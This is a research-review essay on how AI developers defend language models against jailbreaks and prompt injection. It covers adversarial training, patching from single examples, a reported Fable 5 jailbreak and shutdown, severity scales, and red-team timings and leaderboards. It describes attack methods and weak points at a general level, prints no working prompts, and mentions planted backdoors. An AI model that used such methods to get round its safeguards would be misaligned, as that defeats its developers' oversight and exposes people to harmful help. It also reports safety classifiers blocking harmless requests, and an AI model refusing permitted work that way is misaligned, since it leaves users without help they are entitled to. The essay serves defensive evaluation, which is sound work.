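Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training on images gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training. This is difficult because generating attacks can take a lot of computing. In the Go arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker trained with about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the main reinforcement learning stage of its recent models. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The attacker earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. Most of this work concerned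 prompt injection, and the attacker had less training on jailbreaks.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could refine each attack by testing it on the defender, and one that learned as the defender improved. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, including against attacks from outside their training.

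OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on only the weaker half of a set of successful attacks, holding back the stronger half and some scenarios. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks it had not seen. On one especially difficult class of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a human-written collection from a 2025 public competition.

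These are the strongest results so far for adversarial training of a commercial language model, but none comes from a test against a new and determined human opponent. The people in the competition had written their attacks for older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. In another test, attacks on unfamiliar scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, but they came from GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped train the model. The Go program in the nine-round arms race also did well against familiar opponents, then lost to a separately trained adversary.

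*CoDeL* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trains an attacker and a defender together to protect AI agents from prompt injection, then tests the defender, without further training, against other researchers' adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in one set of tests and 12.4% in another, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the best alternative defence, Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. The set-ups may have differed, but the much lower rates here suggest that the adaptive attacks in the *CoDeL* tests were fairly weak, so the ranking of the defences is more informative than the 8.1% figure.

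### What the training set needs

The amount of adversarial training is a poor guide to how well it protects against new attacks. Between May and December 2023, KataGo's developers more than doubled the program's training on ring positions. A retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May version, and one trained further won 65% against the December version at the same search depth.

The strength and recency of the training attacks matter more. Howe and colleagues found that training against strong attacks protects against weak ones much more than the reverse, and Wallace and colleagues got better results by training on attacks made for the current version of the model. A developer who trains on a public list of old jailbreaks gets neither benefit.

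Varied attacks are harder to achieve, because automated attackers tend to settle on whatever works. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often collapsed into a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against nine different defenders learned to look for each one's particular weakness, and its attacks on one often failed on the others. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports the same collapse when attacker and defender train together, and says it may leave the defender exposed to unfamiliar attacks. A diverse group of defenders pushes an attacker to vary its attacks, much as differences in immunity between hosts push a pathogen to vary.

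Varied training examples still have to include what the developer is trying to stop. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. Training on 128 to 256 examples that contained the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor. General safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, by training models while disturbing their internal activity. This is some evidence that training against a broader set of disturbances can make up for missing examples.

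Adversarial training also needs to keep including old attacks, or the model can lose its resistance to them. Dai and colleagues trained an image model to resist four types of attack in turn. After it trained on the shifting attack, its accuracy under that attack was 54.5%. Training on the next type alone reduced this to 11.17%, and training on the one after that reduced it to 3.93%. When they mixed the earlier attacks into each new stage, the model finished with 44.81% accuracy under the shifting attack, and adding the penalty on score changes raised this to 58.5%. Rerunning old jailbreaks after each patch, as OpenAI does, would reveal such forgetting, but preventing it requires training on them again.

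## What happens after one jailbreak is patched

Developers can train a model against thousands of attacks before release, but when a new jailbreak appears afterwards, they may have only one example of it and little time to stop it. A controlled experiment in 2024 measured how well a patch based on so few examples can work. In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch a jailbreak of its model Fable 5 in public, after US export controls led the company to take the model offline.

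### A patch made from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from the view that no existing defence stops every jailbreak. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to. To test this, they updated a defence using one or a few successful examples of each of six published jailbreaking strategies. They then tested it on new harmful requests, using both the original strategies and a modified version of each that they had left out of the update.

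The main defence was a classifier that checks each prompt before the model answers it. One example is too little to train a classifier on, so for each strategy Peng and colleagues had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations of the observed attack with different harmful requests. They call this step proliferation. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations, mixed with harmless requests, and used it to protect GPT-4o and two small open models.

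After retraining on one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of the same strategies by an average of 99.6%, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. If both kinds of attack had originally worked half the time, the same strategies would now work about 0.2% of the time and the modified versions about 3.2%. The patch stopped most variants, but modifying an attack still made it much more likely to work.

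Peng and colleagues also tried four other ways of using the same examples. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules that, after a single example, cut the success of the same strategies more than fifteenfold but were much weaker against modified versions. A simple statistical classifier, trained on numerical summaries of the prompts, had the same problem. Results held up better when the researchers gave the original classifier the five most similar known attacks to compare with each new prompt. The last method, adding protective text to the user's prompt, sometimes worked better against modified attacks than against the originals. The text-matching rules probably failed against modified attacks because an attacker can easily change the wording, which is also why the memory of exact wording that Weng and colleagues tested failed.

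Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and modified strategies. With 1,000 imitations of each strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Replacing the weakest imitating model with the strongest had a smaller effect, lowering attack success by about 40%, and success did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The method trains the classifier on variants before attackers use them, but only on those the imitating model happens to write.

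Every method also made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured this on real ChatGPT conversations and considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier's increase was minimal, but they had set its blocking threshold to match the original system's refusal rate and trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of conversations. A developer whose users ask different questions could see more false positives.

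The experiment did not include attackers who adapted to the patch. Peng and colleagues fixed the modified strategies in advance, and they warn that people who know how a developer makes its patches might design attacks to get round them. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested with adaptive attacks, which gives reason to take that warning seriously. The experiment also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. Even if the developer can, the first attackers have already succeeded, so Peng and colleagues think rapid response alone may not be enough where a single answer could do great damage.

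Anthropic, where some of these researchers worked, later trained Fable 5's classifiers in a similar way. It collected harmful conversations about cybersecurity, altered them to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic says it based this design on its own earlier classifiers, so any influence from the 2024 experiment is a guess. It also announced at Fable 5's launch that it would keep all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to notice and study new jailbreaks.

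### Attacks on Fable 5 before its release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without safeguards, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, so an attacker needs a jailbreak to get more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 provides.

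Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. To test them, it set tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to a lack of ability. It then ran a bounty with the security company Gray Swan. By 5 June, participants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked for only one task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had legitimate as well as harmful uses.

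Participants made the 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Its safeguards were similar, with the same classifier but a different version of the monitor that reads the model's internal activity. A private bounty did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic says participants could not automate attacks at scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. It estimates that the public attempts took about 1,000 hours in total, or an average of 36 seconds each. Many were probably quick variations, so the number of attempts makes the test look more demanding than it was.

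Other testers got further. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in the short time it had, and the company Trajectory Labs came close to measuring how much work a patch creates for an attacker. Trajectory Labs had found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox flaw despite an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards. Its professional team needed five days of work to adapt this jailbreak to the version of the safeguards that Anthropic launched. Without knowing how long the original jailbreak took, we cannot tell whether the adapted one was harder to make.

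Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that got past Anthropic's classifier in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The team got answers to some single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning.

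On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

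### How much the jailbreak gave away

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the results as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic gave a fuller account. Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

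Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that software defenders would normally ask, and that Fable 5 had done what it was meant to do. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...".

People familiar with Amazon's report told Axios that the jailbreak reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An administration official said the government did not see other models as such a threat because none was as capable. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the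 order, since Nolan also mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

Anthropic and officials could have agreed on what Amazon's researchers obtained and still disagreed about how dangerous it was. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its results, which weaker models could match. Officials feared it could also unlock the stronger abilities that the safeguards blocked. A technique that gets past a classifier on an easy task might also work on a hard one, and only further testing can show whether it does. Anthropic reviewed the technique and concluded that it did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

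The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic and Moussouris, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, and the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. The exploit code is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block, which included exploit development. The code was a mild example, a demonstration that a small model could also have written, but writing it was closer to what the safeguards exist to prevent than finding the vulnerabilities was.

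### The patch and its cost

Anthropic patched the jailbreak even though it considered it minor. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It says the model may still give some information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

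The 99% figure measures how well the patch blocks the attack it targeted. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the retrained classifier blocked its target attack about as well, but modified attacks got through much more often. Anthropic gave no figure for modified versions of Amazon's technique, so how well the patch blocks them is unknown.

Even against the original technique, a patch that blocks 99% of attempts gives less protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The patch works much better if account monitoring detects the failed attempts and stops the attacker early.

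Anthropic reports that the patch's new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a rate. Peng and colleagues had blocked their attacks with hardly any extra refusals, but those attacks asked for plainly harmful things, while Amazon's researchers had asked for something close to ordinary defensive work. Such requests are hard to block without also blocking some legitimate ones, so the patch in effect widened the classifier's safety margin.

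The patch took very little away from people who wanted what Amazon's researchers had obtained. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The patch could make a real difference only if the technique, or a more developed version of it, could have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

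### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

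Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain (how far it goes beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

Anthropic scores jailbreaks for breadth, and one that works for just one vulnerability scores zero. It gives two reasons for scoring breadth. First, an attacker can use a broad technique against many targets or repeat it on a large scale, which does far more damage than a technique that works once. Second, many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all. If a plan has ten steps and a technique has an independent 90% chance of working for each, it covers the whole plan about 35% of the time. With a 50%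 chance per step, that falls to about 0.1%.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what else is available when reviewers score it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. This suggests that some patches only have to last until the ability they block is widely available elsewhere, or until defenders have fixed the flaws it would expose.

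If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad it is. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would get that score, since weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did. But reviewers who try a broad jailbreak only on easy tasks could score it as harmless and never examine its breadth. Officials had roughly this worry about Fable 5. The scale would settle such a dispute only if reviewers also tested the technique on tasks that weaker models cannot do.

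The scale also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Others besides Amazon also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. In June, Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported on a claim by an independent researcher. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. The bug bounty company 0DIN claimed that it already had eleven jailbreaks when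 Amazon's made headlines, but this remains unconfirmed.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model with updated safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and still none for Fable 5. This claim is narrow, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is easy to find, easy to use and universal, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not qualify, and neither would a narrow one that anybody could use.

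Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task. It reported 11 possible breaks, four of which ended in a working exploit, each time with essential help from a less capable model. Anthropic points out that its policy allows nearly everything Fable 5.1 contributed, and expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided. Even so, the testers reached a harmful result without getting a clearly forbidden answer from the protected model, so an attacker who can do this does not need to defeat the classifier.

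Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a wide range of strategies and obtained useful information for only two of 200 questions, both of which had legitimate as well as harmful uses. In Anthropic's internal test with another automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5.

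These results are encouraging for Anthropic's safeguards in general, but they do not show whether the June patch lasted. Fable 5.1 was a different model with different safeguards, and none of the testers reported trying variants of Amazon's technique.

Anthropic had also changed what it was trying to block. Two months after Fable 5 returned with a patch against the behaviour Amazon had reported, its successor, Fable 5.1, allowed much of it. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code, the readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form outsiders usually have when they lack the source code, because Anthropic considers these searches more often meant for attacks. Its safeguards also flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, before the June patch increased these false alarms. Anthropic does not link the change to Amazon's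 report, but finding vulnerabilities in source code seems to be most of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak for.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes the same division as before, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version and a Mythos version for approved organisations. It had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. This may reduce the harm from false positives on the public model, because more defenders can legitimately use Mythos instead. The release adds no evidence about how long a particular patch lasts.

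### Which outcome the record supports

None of these tests or public claims confirms that a new jailbreak replaced the one in Amazon's report. This could be outcome (a), where the attack stops and nothing replaces it. But attackers had little reason to look for a replacement, because they could get the same help from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak, and later much of it from Fable 5.1. For anyone who wanted only that help, the result was closer to outcome (b), an equally easy replacement, except that the replacement was another model instead of another jailbreak.

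The evidence about more harmful tasks comes from before the release. Trajectory Labs restored its Firefox attack after Anthropic changed the safeguards, which rules out (a) in that case. The work took five days. If the original jailbreak took less time, this fits outcome (c), a replacement that takes more work; otherwise it fits (b). The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports (c) more clearly. Modified attacks still worked against the retrained classifier, but an attacker would have needed about 16 times as many attempts for each success. The modifications were chosen in advance, and an attacker who studied the patched system might need fewer attempts.

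## Whether deployed safeguards are getting harder to break

Several organisations have measured how much work it takes to break successive models. If attackers could replace every blocked jailbreak with another that took the same effort, each new model would take about as long to break as the last, however many patches its developer had made. The results contradict this prediction for some developers and some kinds of harm, but not for all.

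### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. The report compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model help with biological misuse. Finding one for the first model took 10 minutes, and it worked on 98% of requests. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and it worked on 89%.

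The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Better safeguards had made attacks harder but had not stopped them, which is outcome (c).

The fortyfold increase arose partly because the expert could break the first model with a public attack but needed a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. If the first model's developer had patched that attack, the expert might have needed hours there too. The seven-hour jailbreak would also take only minutes to use once somebody published it.

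### Investment and capability

The institute attributes the progress mainly to the effort some developers put into their defences. These developers trained models to reason about whether to refuse, added classifiers that monitor conversations, and worked harder to find universal jailbreaks and patch them quickly. The comparison can't separate the effect of patching from that of the other measures. The results are evidence that attackers can't always keep up with little effort, but they are weaker evidence that patching in particular made the difference.

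General improvements in AI seem to have done little to make safeguards harder to break. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, recalls in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse reliably. In a public competition to attack AI agents, more capable models did resist slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute warns that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it.

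Strong protection was also confined to the places where developers had invested in it. The UK AI Security Institute and Davies give three comparisons of the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak:

| What differed | Less protected | More protected |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
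| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (hosted) |

Biology may be easier to defend because dangerous biological requests have fewer harmless uses, so developers can block them with fewer false positives. Some classifiers also cover only one kind of harm, just as the first pneumococcal vaccine covered only some types of the bacterium.

### Tests in 2026

The institute's next published time was for a different kind of harm, cybersecurity misuse. In 2026 it developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so the test doesn't show whether the patches made the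 next jailbreak harder to find.

Six hours is far more than the 10 minutes the institute needed for requests outside biology on an earlier model, which suggests that strong protection has spread to cybersecurity. However, the institute did not specify which requests took 10 minutes or whose model it was. Six hours is also slightly less than the biological jailbreak took in 2025, so there is no sign of a second fortyfold increase.

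OpenAI's next model went through several rounds of testing before its launch. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's own account of the results. The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, some within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. If it patched the system between rounds, the testers found another universal jailbreak after each patch. The summary doesn't give the time taken in each round, which would show whether new jailbreaks were getting harder to find.

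Anthropic's Fable 5 did better, since neither the institute nor the bounty produced a universal jailbreak. These failed searches give only a minimum for the effort needed to find one.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Gleave, also reports that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. The institute found some GPT-5.6 jailbreaks within hours, which is hard to reconcile with Gleave's estimate of weeks. The institute's team may be unusually well prepared, or the two organisations may define a break differently.

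For most of a decade, Gleave believed that defenders could not win. He now thinks they have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. Such an attacker needs the model to understand a harmful aim and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, while fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label. Gleave is less hopeful about requests that also have legitimate uses, which include much of cybersecurity.

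Davies was more pessimistic in December 2025. Whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and Davies thought developers were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. Both expect attacks to become harder to carry out, but they disagree about whether attacks will eventually become too hard for even the best attackers. Two or three timed tests a year are too few to settle that.

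### What expert hours leave out

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. One difficulty is that the time needed depends so much on who is attacking. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

People differ widely in their ability to break safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models. About three quarters of them never succeeded, while the other 1,179 succeeded 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. An average over all participants would obscure the results of this successful minority, who matter most. The models varied too, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding against the hardest and 11.4% against the easiest.

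Attackers also learn between tests. Davies's team had been breaking models for two years, so it brought more experience and tools to each new one. If it took six hours to break each of two successive models, the second could well have had better safeguards, because the team was more skilled by then. To measure the safeguards alone, the institute would have to give old and new models to the same people at the same time, or to new teams of similar skill. The uncorrected times may be more useful for estimating the danger, since real attackers learn too.

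Automation could sharply reduce the measured expert time needed to break a safeguard, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack method. Once someone has built such a tool, computing can replace much of the expert's work. But using the tool still takes skill, as Trajectory Labs' limited success with it on Fable 5 suggests.

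The fortyfold increase also depends on the choice of models, since it comes from comparing just one pair. The institute acknowledges that progress can seem rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it measures. It has worked especially closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, which invest heavily in safeguards, so a random sample of new models would probably show a smaller improvement.

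Even a perfect measure of an attacker's effort would leave out what the attacker gains. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it rates them on capability gains and scope as well as ease of use, much like the scale Anthropic drafted after the Amazon report.

It would also omit how safeguards affect ordinary users. A developer can make any model harder to break by blocking more harmless requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the safeguards treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a developer can't do well just by refusing more.

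### Old attacks make a poor test

Most published scores come from running a set of known attacks on each new model. This takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but a high score may mean only that the developer has patched or trained against those attacks, and the model may still be vulnerable to new ones.

A fixed test also measures an average success rate across attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks, of which two always work on a model and 98 never do. The attack success rate is 2%, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find the two that work and can then succeed every time by using only those. An adaptive attacker can also change the 98 failed attacks until some of them work.

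Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences in October 2025. Most had looked nearly unbreakable against fixed attacks, but they no longer did once the attacks were adapted to them.

*aiXamine* (2026) found a similar gap in commercial models. It scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they withstood two sets of direct jailbreaks and one adaptive attack:

| Model | First direct set | Second direct set | Adaptive attack |
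|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

Grok 4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on both sets of direct attacks, but only about half as well against the adaptive attack. A customer who compared only the first two columns would have picked the model that was easier to break.

Testing against one adaptive attack is not enough either. Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models resisted it better than any of the commercial models, scoring 98 and 99. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals with little effort, so a score based only on prompts greatly overstates how well the model is protected.

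### Differences between developers

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI in July 2026, compares four developers' models under nearly identical conditions. The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined the components at random for 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it obtained detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

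| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. It is a statistical lower limit, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for either model. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

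The expert's choices raised the success rate per jailbreak about twelvefold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they mostly worked in the same areas where random combinations had already done well. Expertise made attacks on these weak points more reliable but did not reveal a different set. A developer could therefore use a low-effort random search to find where it most needs to improve.

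Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them word for word, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated versions but thought the underlying mechanisms would still work. They did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where hundreds of the rewritten combinations were universal, but none was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the widely circulated versions had indeed been patched, protection on the first two models was largely limited to specific wordings, while the other two were protected against many variants of the same attacks.

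The comparison across versions is less encouraging. With the expert's combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had as many as before or more, and under random search it had more overall. This developer's safeguards became harder to break in one area but stayed the same or became easier to break elsewhere, as the institute's figures on targeted investment would suggest. Gleave notes that Gemini's safeguards are also much stronger in biology than in most other areas, and takes this as a sign that these companies know how to protect a model but have not yet done so in every area.

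The leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are getting harder to break, because their previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences. They say recent testing by their team and others found the current safeguards much more robust than earlier ones.

They also left out every attack that adjusts to a model's responses, mainly because such attacks cost too much to run on this scale. This may have affected the result for GPT-5.5, which withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test even though the UK institute had broken it in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between, so the two results may concern different versions. Still, Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard and do not consider a model secure just because it passes. Their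 automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the weaker models probably have more universal jailbreaks than the table shows.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. The pause will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which Amodei said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

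The six-week delay in that headline is a separate decision. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted this (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them, and that AI is now advancing fast enough that developers need to slow down to get such things right.

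Amodei did not say that the classifiers had become easier to break. A more capable model is more useful to a successful attacker, so attackers have reason to put more effort into breaking it, and each success can do more damage. Safeguards can therefore become harder to break every year and still provide less protection than the models require. To keep the risk from growing, the effort measured in these tests would have to rise at least as fast as the value of a jailbreak, which none of the tests measures.

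The UK AI Security Institute sets a more limited goal for safeguards, which is to buy time. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall, so dangerous abilities eventually reach poorly protected models. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay this while governments and defenders prepare. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a safeguard that held for a year would lose most of its usefulness before the year ended against an attacker who could wait for an open model.

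Pausing a release also delays attacks by the public, who can't jailbreak a model they can't use. But a pause doesn't restrain other developers, and FAR.AI's results show that two of them were already selling leading models that cost less than $300 to break.

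## Forecasting the next influenza strain and the next jailbreak

Developers mostly patch a jailbreak after somebody has used it. Influenza vaccine makers have to forecast the next strain, because a new vaccine takes most of a year to reach patients, and decades of data show how well their forecasting works. Researchers have far less data on jailbreaks, but one collection covers ten months, which is long enough to show a defence going out of date.

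### How WHO chooses vaccine strains

The World Health Organization (WHO) meets every February to recommend viruses for the next northern winter's vaccine, and every September for the next southern winter's. National authorities then approve the vaccines for their own countries, as WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) explains. The vaccine usually contains two influenza A viruses, one H1N1 and one H3N2, and one virus from an influenza B lineage.

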